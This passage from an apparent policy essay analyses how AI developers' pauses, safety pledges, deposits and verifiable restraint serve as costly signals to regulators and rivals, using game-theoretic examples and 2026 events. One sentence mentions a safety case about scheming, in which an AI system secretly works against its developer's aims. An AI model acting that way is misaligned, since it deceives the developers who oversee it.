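In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon described two ways a government can make its threats and promises believable. It can sink costs, giving up something now that it won't get back whatever it does later. Or it can tie its hands, for example by making a threat so publicly that backing down would humiliate it. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noted that these methods differ both in when the cost falls and in whether it depends on later conduct. Sunk costs fall now regardless of conduct, while tied-hands costs fall later and only on a government that breaks its word. Quek added the two missing combinations: installment costs, which fall later regardless of conduct, and reducible costs, which a government bears now but can recover by keeping its word.

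| Kind of cost | When the developer pays | Effect of later conduct | Example for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | None | Revenue lost during a pause |
| Tied hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | A contract with a penalty for releasing an untested model |
| Installment | Later | None | Engineers moved to safety work for several years |
| Reducible | Now | It recovers the cost if it keeps its word | A deposit that a third party returns if the developer follows its safety rules |

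Sunk and installment costs can only be evidence of the developer's type. A company that has lost six weeks of sales has lost them whether or not it is careful next year, so the loss gives it no new reason to be careful. Tied hands and reducible costs make misconduct less profitable, so they can make even a careless developer behave better.

Most acts of restraint combine several kinds of cost. In Anthropic's November 2026 delay, the lost weeks were a sunk cost once they had passed, the staff transfers were an installment cost, and the public announcement tied the company's hands slightly, because resuming early would have been embarrassing.

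Observers must also judge whether a developer will keep bearing installment costs. Quek distinguishes installments that the sender cannot avoid from those it can stop. Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people, left in May 2024. He had concluded that management did not intend to give his team the resources it had promised, according to Fortune (2024), and OpenAI then disbanded the team. Anyone who had counted the whole promise as a cost OpenAI had to bear would have overestimated its caution.

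Quek ran four survey experiments, one for each kind of cost, with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X was threatening to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. They learned that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly." They rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. The table gives their average ratings.

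| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Low costs made the threat more believable only when they were reducible. A low cost of any of the other three kinds did no better than no cost, perhaps because a half-hearted effort suggests that the sender isn't willing to make a larger one. High sunk and tied-hands costs did make the threat more believable, but the difference between a high installment cost and none was small enough to be due to chance.

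If audiences judge AI developers in the same way, a very short pause may be no more convincing than a statement. But the experiments provide little evidence about which kind of cost is most convincing overall. Ratings for the four threats that cost nothing ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so wording alone changed ratings by more than a point. Participants also judged threats to fight rather than promises to hold back, and Country X was hypothetical, so its conduct could not show whether their judgments were right.

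### The GPT-4 system card and the first Claude

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, brought the four kinds of cost into the AI debate. It was published by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, and Toner was also on OpenAI's board. The study was meant to help policymakers judge the intentions of governments and companies. It gives examples of each kind of cost: public commitments to test AI models (tied hands), large investments in testing facilities (sunk costs), continuing verification of AI systems (installment costs), and investments in models that are easier to interpret, which may pay for themselves over time (reducible costs).

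The study compared two acts that went further than public statements. In March 2023 OpenAI published a "system card" with GPT-4, describing the model's risks and what the company had done about them. Anthropic held back a finished first version of its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similar product. The study found the system card less successful as a signal of commitment to safety, because OpenAI's release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it and seemed to set off a rush among competitors. It praised Anthropic for showing it was willing to avoid such a rush and forgo revenue.

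The study classed Anthropic's lost revenue as an installment cost. That fits when the company decided to wait, because the losses were still to come. Once Claude was on sale, though, the cost was sunk. Policymakers could still learn something from the delay about Anthropic's type in 2022, but it gave the company no reason to hold back its next model.

In early 2025, at an event recorded in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the interviewer asked Amodei for examples that would answer a cynic who thought the company's mission was just marketing. Amodei said that shortly before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic delayed Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety properties and whether it wanted to start a race. He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences" but gave no figure.

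His account agrees with the study that the delay happened and was expensive, but his two reasons for it differ as evidence of caution. A careless developer might also hold back a product it doesn't yet understand, but it would have little reason to give up first place to prevent a race. The study's description of when the delay ended fits the second reason better, because a competitor's launch would not have made Claude safer but did mean that Anthropic could no longer be the one to start the race. Outsiders still have to rely on Anthropic's word for the planned release date, as they do for its 2026 delay.

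The comparison caused a dispute inside OpenAI. Sam Altman reprimanded Toner in an email, saying that the paper put the company at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, according to a New York Times report relayed by Futurism. Altman then played board members against each other to try to remove her, according to a New Yorker report relayed by The Decoder. The dispute was about whether a director should publish such criticism, so it does not bear on whether the delay was good evidence of caution. It does suggest that Altman thought regulators would pay attention to the comparison.

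### When the later gain dwarfs today's cost

A developer that wins an audience's trust may be able to abuse it later. For instance, a regulator might exempt a trusted company from outside testing, and the company might then release a far more powerful model that it has barely tested.

In the running example, being believed careful is worth 60, and a week's pause costs a careless developer 10 and a careful one 4. A six-week pause was enough to deter copying. If a careless developer expects to gain another 100 from abusing the trust later, being believed careful is worth 160 to it, and it will copy any pause shorter than 16 weeks. The careful developer won't abuse the trust and still gains only 60, so it will pause for at most 15 weeks. That is too short to deter copying, so no pause can distinguish the two developers.

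If G is the careless developer's later gain, a pause can separate the types only when

(B + G)/*d* ≤ B/*c*, or equivalently G ≤ B(*d*/*c* − 1).

With these numbers the limit is 90.

| Later gain from abusing trust | Shortest pause that deters copying | What the careful developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 weeks | 36 |
| 50 | 11 weeks | 16 |
| 90 | 15 weeks | 0 |
| 100 | 16 weeks | −4, so it does not pause |

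The signal still fails under partial pooling, in which only some careless developers copy a ten-week pause. Suppose that the later gain, like the reward, is proportional to the audience's belief that a developer who pauses is careful. Careless developers copy the pause until that belief falls to 10/16, or about 0.63, when copying no longer benefits them. The careful developer then receives 37.5 for a pause that costs it 40, so it would rather not pause.

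The result depends on the careful developer having nothing to gain later. If it could use the audience's trust to do good, such as helping to write sensible safety standards, and values that good at 40, it will accept a pause of up to 25 weeks. Any pause from 16 to 25 weeks then distinguishes it from the careless developer. The careless developer's gain may also be uncertain. If it has only an even chance of getting the 100, its expected gain is 50, and a pause of 11 weeks is enough to tell the two apart.

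Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this the power-shift problem. They ask how the United States could convince rival countries that it would not use vastly superior AI to threaten their survival. In their game, the US government knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but the rival does not. The government sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to start a war to stop the United States from getting the AI. If there is no war, the United States gains an overwhelming advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

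Suppose the United States would lose 50 in a war, and that dominating the rival is worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would give up as much as 50 to avoid war. An aggressive one would give up as much as 150, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate. The aggressive government will therefore match any sunk or installment cost that the restrained one can bear, so neither kind of cost distinguishes them.

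The problem is less severe for AI developers. A signal costs both types the same in Patell and Guest's game, which already rules out the kind of separation Spence described. But a pause costs a careful developer less than a careless one, so it can still separate them when the later gain is modest.

Tied hands, by contrast, restrain even an aggressive government if it would lose at least 100 whenever it exploited its advantage. Both types then send the signal and behave well, so the rival never learns which type it is facing, but it doesn't need to know. Patell and Guest find one exception. An aggressive government might prefer an early war to leaving its advantage unused, and so reveal its type by refusing to tie its hands.

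Reducible costs have the same effect if the government recovers its money only by refraining. A developer could deposit 110 with a third party and forfeit the money if it abused the audience's trust. A careless developer would then get 100 − 110 = −10 from abuse, so it would no longer have an extra reason to copy the pause, and a six-week pause would again separate the two types. With a deposit of 70, the careless developer would still gain 30 from abuse, so the shortest separating pause would be nine weeks, and the careful developer would keep 24.

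Patell and Guest discuss several problems with such deposits. If the third party returns the money on a fixed date, an aggressive government can wait until then and attack. A sum that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country that has grown rich from AI. And a government with overwhelming power might take the deposit back. They suggest, among other things, keeping a large number of AI chips in a foreign country that could seize or destroy them. The United States could continue using the chips remotely, so the deposit could stay in place indefinitely.

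A company could do something similar by giving an independent body the power to switch off some of its rented chips. It could also deposit its own shares instead of cash, so the penalty would grow with the company's value. Courts can enforce an agreement against a company far more easily than against a superpower, so deposits seem more practical for developers than for the governments Patell and Guest had in mind. But the law offers less protection if a developer becomes powerful enough to influence the people who enforce it.

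Another option is to make misconduct impossible, for example by building AI systems that lack certain dangerous abilities or refuse to use them. Rivals would have to verify that the systems worked as described, that no secret ones existed, and that the permitted systems would not help build unrestricted successors. An AI developer that promised never to build a certain kind of model would face similar doubts.

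An audience doesn't always need such strong guarantees, though. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may be unsure whether the United States could gain an overwhelming advantage or keep one for long. A modest increase in trust might then be enough to prevent a war. Likewise, a regulator that expects competitors to catch up with a leading developer within a year may only need to trust it for that year.

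### When the developer itself changes

Like Rosenstock, Patell and Guest point out that a company's caution can change with its management, which they call the type-shift problem. They add that people's aims may change as they get closer to having power.

Suppose a pause has proved that a developer is careful, but each year there is a 10 percent chance that it becomes careless and stays that way. After five years without further evidence, the probability that it is still careful is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent.

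How much drift an audience can tolerate depends on what it stands to lose. In Patell and Guest's model, a restrained government turns aggressive with probability *p* before it gains its advantage. The rival stays at peace only if *p* is no greater than the loss from war divided by the loss from being dominated. If domination would be 20 times as bad as war, the rival won't stay at peace when *p* is above 5 percent. A regulator deciding whether to relax supervision of an apparently careful developer could make the same comparison.

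Patell and Guest apply this result to tied hands, but it assumes that a government that turned aggressive would exploit its advantage. If the penalty exceeds the gain for every type, as in their tied-hands solution, a government will still refrain after its type changes. Drift therefore weakens sunk and installment costs most, because they work only by revealing the type. It weakens tied hands only if the new leaders value the gain from misconduct above the penalty, or can escape the penalty.

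OpenAI shows how quickly the relevant people can leave. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* listed the recent departures of the head of ethics (who had stayed for less than a year), the head of safety systems, a former head of mission alignment, and a former leader of AI safety teams. Outsiders who trusted OpenAI because of these people have to reassess the company. The departures don't prove that it became less careful, since the successors may care just as much.

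Toner still called OpenAI's August pause a positive sign. According to Axios, she thinks pacing AI means giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, rather than setting a fixed delay. Axios added that there was no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic would take enough time before their next models.

Installment costs give the audience fresh evidence about a developer's current managers for as long as the developer keeps incurring them, an advantage here that Patell and Guest's formal model leaves out. If new managers send the safety engineers back to their old teams, word may get out, whereas a pause that ended two years ago can't reveal such a change. Patell and Guest make a similar case for regular diplomacy, which renews a government's reassurances and may show that its aims are changing.

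### Good conduct while the stakes are low

A long record of good behavior seems better evidence of caution than a single pause. However, a careless developer may also behave well for years to be trusted when it matters.

Two papers from 1982 explain how this works: *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, by David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. Both papers model a chain store that faces possible competitors in one town after another. A price war in any town loses money, so an ordinary store would rather share the market. But there is a small chance that the store is tough, meaning that it likes price wars.

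If everyone knew that the store was ordinary, it would not fight in the last town, because it would have no later competitors to deter. Competitors would know this, so fighting in the second-to-last town would not deter anyone either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. If competitors have a little doubt about whether the store is ordinary, an ordinary store fights early on so that they continue to think it might be tough, and they stay away. Near the end, its reputation is worth less and it sometimes gives in.

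Even a very small chance that the store is tough can deter a competitor. Suppose that, in Kreps and Wilson's model, a competitor would gain as much by sharing the market as it would lose in a price war. With ten towns to go, it stays out if the probability that the store is tough exceeds 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

For an AI developer, behaving carefully is the equivalent of fighting a price war. Suppose the audience's prior is 0.7, so a developer with a clean record earns 42 a year, and the developer expects to need the audience for another five years. Its reputation is then worth 210. A careless developer will pass up chances to gain 20, 50 or 100 by cutting corners, just as a careful one does, so the audience's belief should stay at 0.7. The careless developer will cut corners when doing so gains it 300. If it expects that chance, it has even more reason to behave well until then.

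Resisting a temptation is evidence of caution only if some careless developers would have given in. If half of them would have, an audience that was 70% confident the developer is cautious becomes 82% confident. This is a reason to give more weight to a developer that withholds a very profitable model, or lets a rival take the lead, than to one that has made many small sacrifices.

It also matters how long the developer will need the audience. Patell and Guest note that a country with overwhelming power might stop caring what other countries think. A developer that had become too important to shut down might similarly stop caring about regulators' trust. The reputation models also assume that everyone can see what the store did in each town, but a developer can often cut corners unnoticed, so its clean record may only mean that nobody caught it.

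### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set levels of danger for its models and required stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic also pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. With this pledge, the company tried to tie its own hands, because it would lose credibility if it continued without them. Amodei said in 2025 that other companies had adopted similar policies within months, and that Anthropic's commitments had "held up pretty well" so far.

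They had hardly been tested, though. Amodei said at the same event that Anthropic's models were still at the second level, where the risks are comparable to those of other technologies. He expected them to reach the third level soon, perhaps that year, but thought the company could block a narrow range of dangerous tasks without making the models less commercially viable. A careless developer might also have kept the promise under these conditions, so the record up to 2025 was weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if safety required it to stop.

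In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. To explain the company's decision, Qi quotes Jared Kaplan's argument that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone if rivals carried on. On this view, a careful developer that stops only lets the least cautious developers set the pace.

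Critics thought the promise lasted only while keeping it required little sacrifice. Tech Trenches expressed this view in the title of its essay, *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, and Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

The running example can fit both readings. Suppose a pledge requires a 12-week pause, and a developer that breaks it loses its whole reward of 60. Pausing would cost a careless developer 120, so it breaks the pledge. It would cost a careful one only 48, so it keeps the pledge, and the audience can tell them apart. But if the careful developer believes rivals will undo most of the pause's benefit, its weekly cost rises from 4 to 8. The pause would then cost it 96, so it breaks the pledge too.

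The withdrawal is therefore only moderate evidence that Anthropic is careless. If 60 percent of careful developers and 90 percent of careless ones would have dropped such a pledge under the competitive pressure of 2026, a prior probability of 0.7 that Anthropic is careful falls to 0.61. These percentages are guesses, but the figure for careful developers can't be very low if Kaplan's argument persuades people who care about safety.

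Anthropic's policy change is stronger evidence about pledges, since Anthropic had made the promise itself and could rewrite it without anyone's permission. It changed the policy openly, which is more honest than keeping the promise on paper and ignoring it when the time came. But openness made the promise easier to escape, because a company that withdraws a pledge in advance never has to break it. Patell and Guest suggest that a government could make restrictions on its AI systems harder to remove by requiring a public process for changes and an audit if anyone removes them. A developer's pledge would bind it more tightly if the developer could weaken it only after a year's notice or with the consent of an outside body.

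The revised condition also leaves Anthropic a lot of freedom. Amodei thinks leading American companies are usually ahead by a few months at most. If that doesn't count as a significant lead, the policy would seldom call for a pause.

Anthropic nevertheless delayed its next model that same month, without relying on the old pledge. Because no promise forced it to, the delay is better evidence of what its leaders wanted in November 2026 than a delay under a binding pledge would have been. It is worse evidence of what the company will do in 2028, since the same leaders, or new ones, would be free to decide differently.

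## How rivals respond to a developer that holds back

A rival that trusts a developer to hold back may slow down, because it no longer fears falling behind, or speed up, because it has a chance to get ahead. Suppose the rival gets 10 if both companies hold back, 8 if it races alone, −6 if it alone holds back, and 0 if both race. This rival prefers shared restraint to racing alone, perhaps because a rushed system could cause a disaster that would hurt it too.

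Let *q* be the rival's belief that the developer is careful and will hold back. The rival's average payoff is 10*q* − 6(1 − *q*) from holding back and 8*q* from racing, so holding back is at least as good once *q* reaches 0.75. In the regulator's example, a pause that only caution could explain raised belief from 0.5 to 0.86, which would also be enough for this rival to hold back. When developers often paused for unrelated reasons, belief rose only to 0.62, and a rival with that belief would keep racing.

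If racing alone is worth 12 to a rival, it will race no matter how confident it is that the developer will hold back. Even if it is certain, it gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back too. The rival still learns from the pause what kind of company it is competing with, but the pause doesn't lead it to hold back.

A less cautious rival may speed up if it expects the developer to hold back. Suppose it can spend 6 on extra computing power, which will bring in 8 if the developer holds back and nothing if the developer races. It will buy the computing power if it thinks the probability that the developer will hold back is above 6/8, or 0.75. The same evidence of restraint that would persuade a more cautious rival to slow down therefore persuades this one to spend more, and the developer may not know which kind it faces.

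*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, treats safety as a collective action problem. Companies might all prefer that everyone take care, yet each may cut corners because it expects the others to. Cooperation is more likely if companies trust one another, gain a lot from cooperating, lose little if they cooperate and others don't, gain little by cheating, and all suffer if nobody cooperates. The last four conditions each describe one of the rival's payoffs.

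| Change in the rival's payoffs | Belief needed before it holds back |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| 14 instead of 10 if both hold back | 0.50 |
| 4 instead of 8 if it races alone | 0.50 |
| −3 instead of −6 if it alone holds back | 0.60 |
| −3 instead of 0 if both race | 0.60 |

A developer can make restraint more attractive to rivals without gaining more of their trust. For instance, Askell and her coauthors recommended joint safety research. A company that took part would keep the results even if its partners later raced ahead, so it would lose less by having held back.

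### Reassuring a wary rival

Political scientists call trying to convince a wary rival of one's good intentions "reassurance". Andrew Kydd developed influential models of it in a 2000 article and a 2005 book. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) explains that these models usually have two types of state. One would rather cooperate with a cooperative neighbor than exploit it, like the rival that prefers 10 to 8. The other would rather exploit it, like the rival that prefers 12 to 10. States may not know each other's type, and each does worst if it cooperates while the other doesn't, so two states that both want to cooperate may end up in conflict.

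To reassure a rival, a trustworthy state needs a signal that an untrustworthy one wouldn't copy. But the untrustworthy state has more to gain from being trusted, as in Patell and Guest's game. In the AI example, suppose a convincing pause would lead the rival to hold back. A careful developer would then hold back too and get a payoff of 10, while a careless one would race and get 12.

If each week of pausing reduces the careful developer's payoff by 1 and the careless developer's by 2, a pause of 6 to 10 weeks lets the rival tell them apart. The careful developer pauses for 6 weeks and keeps a payoff of 4, compared with the 10 it would have had if the rival had trusted it from the start.

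Yoder finds that the best-known ways of reassuring a rival are typically costly even for honest states. For example, a peaceful government that reduces its army becomes more vulnerable to other countries. By contrast, a government that threatens war and really intends to fight loses nothing by staking its reputation on the threat, because it won't back down. Yoder reached this conclusion by examining signals that other scholars had proposed, and says that how often states use each kind is an empirical question.

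An AI developer that pauses to reassure one rival also lets all the others catch up. Even a careful developer may decide that a convincing pause would sacrifice too much of its lead, so two careful companies may go on racing.

A rival may also misjudge which concern led a developer to pause. Yoder points out that a state trying to reassure others has an incentive to present its cooperative acts as motivated by its goals on the issues those others care about most. Anthropic, for example, gave two reasons for its delay. One was the risk of theft, and a rival can infer little from that reason about whether the company would hold back a dangerous but profitable model.

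The developer also needs reassurance about its rival. If the two have the same payoffs, the developer too must believe there is at least a 75% chance that the other side will hold back. A pause may convince the rival, but the developer learns nothing about the rival from it until the rival makes some sacrifice of its own.

A rival that doesn't hold back in return may still be careful. Yoder describes how Britain, in the late nineteenth century, had trouble judging whether the protectionist United States shared its preference for open trade. The Americans might have opposed an open economic order, or they might have been content to let Britain carry the burden of maintaining it. A careful AI company could likewise let another developer pause and publish better safety methods, then use those methods without losing any time itself.

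### Warnings that rivals may not believe

A pause can also inform rivals about the technology. If a developer stops because its tests have revealed a danger, companies building similar systems may face the same danger. But the developer gains if its rivals slow down, so they have reason to doubt its warning.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examines this problem with two competing laboratories. Each has a private early warning system that gives it evidence of AI risks, and must decide whether to show that evidence to its rival and whether to undertake a costly safety project.

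A true warning from a rival can look manipulative. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory puts the probability that the next generation of models is seriously dangerous at 0.2. Its rival's tests raise an alarm 90 percent of the time if the models are dangerous and 10 percent of the time if they are not. If the rival always reports honestly, an alarm raises the laboratory's estimate to 0.69. If there is an even chance that the rival would report an alarm regardless of its test results, the estimate rises to only 0.30. A laboratory that acts only when the probability exceeds one half would then ignore the warning, even if the rival had been honest.

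The paper's first result is what it calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a system's behavior depends on its past, so reversing a course may take more than preventing it would have. The laboratories fear losing their place in the race, so they wait for extremely strong evidence before they act. As a result, even a compelling warning fails to make them act together.

The other result concerns laboratories that disclose evidence selectively to make a warning look more severe. Suppose a harmless model gives an alarming result in one test out of ten. Two alarming results from two tests would then be strong evidence of danger, because a harmless model would produce them only 1 percent of the time. But a harmless model given ten tests will produce at least two alarming results 26 percent of the time. If a laboratory publishes two alarming results and its rival suspects that it left out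 eight reassuring ones, the rival will largely discount the warning.

According to the paper, a warning is most credible when rivals are close to being able to verify the evidence themselves. In the example with the distrusted alarm, if the laboratory runs an equally accurate test of its own and also gets an alarm, its estimate rises from 0.30 to about 0.80. The paper also assesses how well current early warning systems resist strategic behavior and offers a simple way to score warnings. The scoring method is based on a published safety case about scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developer's aims.

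Pausing could make a laboratory's warning more believable, because a laboratory that keeps training while it raises an alarm benefits if its rivals stop. Stopping first gives up much of that benefit. Anthropic's delay, however, gives rivals no new reason to worry about their own models, because Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted it.

### Restraint that rivals can check

A rival could hold back with more confidence if it could check what other developers were doing. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, written before the November 2024 US election, Brundage argues for investing in such checks. By "benignness" he means that a developer poses no significant danger to third parties. Outsiders should be highly confident that it won't cause a catastrophe by accident or through weak security, that its statements about risks and uses are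 complete and accurate, and that it isn't planning deliberate harm.

Brundage argues that companies and militaries will cut corners more often if they can't tell whether their competitors are taking precautions. Being careful is easier when others are known to be careful too. In the example, more rivals would reach the 0.75 threshold for holding back if they had better evidence.

Unlike costly signaling, this proposal mostly provides evidence of what a developer does rather than how much it would give up. That may be enough for a rival, because the rival loses 6 if it holds back while the developer races, whatever the developer's motives. A careless developer under reliable inspection is therefore as safe a partner as a careful one.

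A developer's claims are hard to verify by inspection. Brundage cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of how outsiders can struggle to verify claims even about cars, which have far fewer uses than AI. A developer that reveals enough to prove its claims may also expose its intellectual property or weaken its security. But inspectors already check chemical plants routinely for weapons production while protecting the plants' trade secrets, and hostile governments have allowed inspectors into nuclear weapons sites.

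Brundage's plan begins with working out what information outsiders need. Governments would track computing power, because otherwise a country or large company could prove that one project was safe while hiding another. The plan also includes inspections, regulation, and rewards for whistleblowers anywhere in the world who expose false claims. He also wants more research and some prominent trials, like the experiment in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions.

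Whistleblower rewards seem especially useful for exposing a fake pause, since the employees who run the training jobs know whether they have stopped. They would help less when the pause is real but the developer gives a falsely flattering reason for it, because fewer people know why managers made the decision. Brundage cautions that proof of benignness wouldn't solve every problem in AI policy, and that decisive proof might require a company or a military to give up more flexibility than it is willing to.

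OpenAI has published figures for its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more.

If every leading developer regularly published perplexity figures for its base models, rivals could see when one of them had stopped improving those models. They still couldn't tell a deliberate pause from a training run that had gone badly. Perplexity also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, and it is hard to compare between companies because their data and methods differ.

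### A pause as a message to China

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, wants a pause partly to influence China. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and "signal seriousness to China," and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks making the risks very small will take many years of slower development. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead, so China would probably have to slow down too.

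Chinese officials could dismiss American calls for a joint slowdown as an attempt to make China slow down alone. They would plausibly find that harder to believe if American companies had already given up part of their lead.

Amodei objects that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. He puts the usual American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months, so a three-month pause could use up a quarter to a half of it. If China would rather race while the United States pauses than have both hold back, it could prolong negotiations while its laboratories catch up.

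Lifland thinks American developers should resume development if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, but go as slowly as they can without losing to China. This limits the loss only if the United States can tell in time that the talks are failing. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz reads Amodei as objecting to a pause that China doesn't join. He thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, and that there are ways to manage the risk of losing it.

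The disagreement depends partly on what China's leaders want. An American pause would give China evidence about the United States, but Americans would learn about China's aims only from its response. The case for a pause is therefore stronger if the pause is long enough to convince China and short enough that the United States would keep most of its lead if China refused to pause too.

Anthropic's delay was hardly a test of this idea. Lifland estimates that postponing one pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, delays dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. By contrast, he expects Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress.

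If these estimates are right, the delay only slightly reduced the American lead in dangerous capabilities, so it gave China little evidence of willingness to sacrifice that lead. China had even less reason to treat the delay as American policy, because President Trump had been skeptical of calls to slow down.

### What rivals did after Anthropic's announcement

Amodei expects rivals to copy good behavior. In what he calls a "Race to the Top," a company shows that responsible practices are possible, and competition for talent and customers pushes others to adopt them. He says this works best if the company is in the lead, but admits that staying in front also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence prompts other companies to pursue it too. Amodei concedes that a company can still influence others from behind, so Anthropic would keep some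 influence if it lost the lead by pausing.

Rivals had expressed support for a slower pace well before November. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed slower development within nine hours on September 12. Outlook India reported that Google DeepMind had not endorsed Amodei's call, but Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, as saying that the "direction is correct" but that the details needed refining. None of these statements required a company to stop anything.

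OpenAI's response to the November announcement was the most visible, or at least the earliest. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that later the same day, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. In their statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, they also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

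Under OpenAI's proposal, a company would have to show that it had dealt with the risks of one level of capability before moving to the next. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the whole industry to agree on common standards, because otherwise a cautious company will lose out to competitors that ignore the risks. The rival that gets −6 when it alone holds back has the same worry.

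OpenAI's statement might well have come from a company that would slow down if others did, or from one that wanted to look cooperative while it carried on. Neither Lotz nor UA.News mentions a matching delay by OpenAI. UA.News adds that OpenAI didn't explain what role governments would play or what would happen to companies that broke the rules, whereas Amodei asked Congress to pass binding ones. OpenAI's pause in September is better evidence of restraint than the statement, but it came before Anthropic's announcement and followed an incident.

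Google kept releasing products. It introduced three Gemini 4 models in November, according to EconoTimes' *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (2026). On December 2, two days after Anthropic's announcement, it launched two more models, for spoken conversation and live translation, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Live And Gemini 4 Live Translate* (2026).

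Google's voice and translation models are weak evidence that it was taking advantage of Anthropic's delay. Google must have started work on them long before November 30, and both were to be part of smart glasses due on December 10. Such products also provide little information about whether Google sped up the training of its most powerful models.

Companies launch models so often that some launches will follow any announcement by chance. If a company launches three models a month at random times, it has about an 18 percent chance of launching at least one in a given two-day period. With three such companies, the chance that at least one does so is about 45 percent.

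OpenAI's statement came within hours, but it may not have been a reply either, since a proposal for industry-wide limits on superintelligence probably took longer than that to prepare. Both companies had recently had incidents with their own models, and Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions were growing as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift. Each company might therefore have published its proposals that week even if the other had not.

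November 30 may also be the wrong date to start looking for a response. Anthropic had disclosed a delay in its share prospectus on October 26, so rivals could have adjusted their plans five weeks before Amodei's essay. If a company slowed down or sped up in early November, comparing its conduct before and after the essay would not reveal that reaction.

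## How regulators read voluntary restraint

A regulator that sees a developer hold back might conclude that this developer needs less supervision, that the whole industry could comply with stricter rules, or that the industry needs no new rules at all. A developer may hold back to encourage any of these conclusions. If it wants fewer inspections, it has to look more careful than its rivals. If it wants stricter rules for everyone, it has to show that they are workable. If it wants no new rules, the industry has to behave well enough that nobody bothers to campaign for a law. Economists have used all three motives to explain why companies voluntarily cut pollution, and Innes and Sam (2008) list them together.

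### Less supervision for one developer

Suppose an inspection costs a regulator 20 and prevents a loss of 100 if the developer is careless, but achieves nothing if the developer is careful. The regulator should stop inspecting once it puts the probability that the developer is careful above 0.8. In the earlier example, a pause that only caution could explain raised this probability to 0.86, which is enough to stop inspecting. When developers also paused for unrelated reasons, the probability rose only to 0.62, so the regulator should keep inspecting.

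Lighter supervision is worth more to a careless developer than to a careful one, because it also helps the careless developer avoid getting caught. Regulators that reward restraint this way should therefore expect careless developers to imitate careful ones more often, as the dirtier companies in Responsible Care did.

A company's good conduct may also depend on supervision. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies must hire private regulators to show that they meet government targets. High-quality regulators pay for the tools and staff to detect unsafe development, while low-quality ones detect nothing. Companies can see which kind they face, and some develop AI safely only under a high-quality regulator. Those companies would stop doing so if the regulator took their good conduct as a reason to relax its supervision.

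How governments pay these regulators matters for the same reason. Suppose high quality costs a regulator 1 and the government offers a bounty of 3 for catching an unsafe company. A high-quality regulator deters unsafe work, so it catches nobody and loses 1. A low-quality regulator also catches nobody but loses nothing, so regulators choose low quality and companies cut corners.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behavior they should have detected. The high-quality regulator then keeps 2, while the low-quality one gets nothing once the government discovers what it missed. The government must therefore still be able to spot unsafe companies itself. Bova and colleagues also warn that generous payments can lead regulators to slow companies down where the risk is low.

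### Restraint that invites a stricter rule

A company's restraint can also show how much a rule would cost. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) explains why a company might exceed environmental standards to bring about stricter ones.

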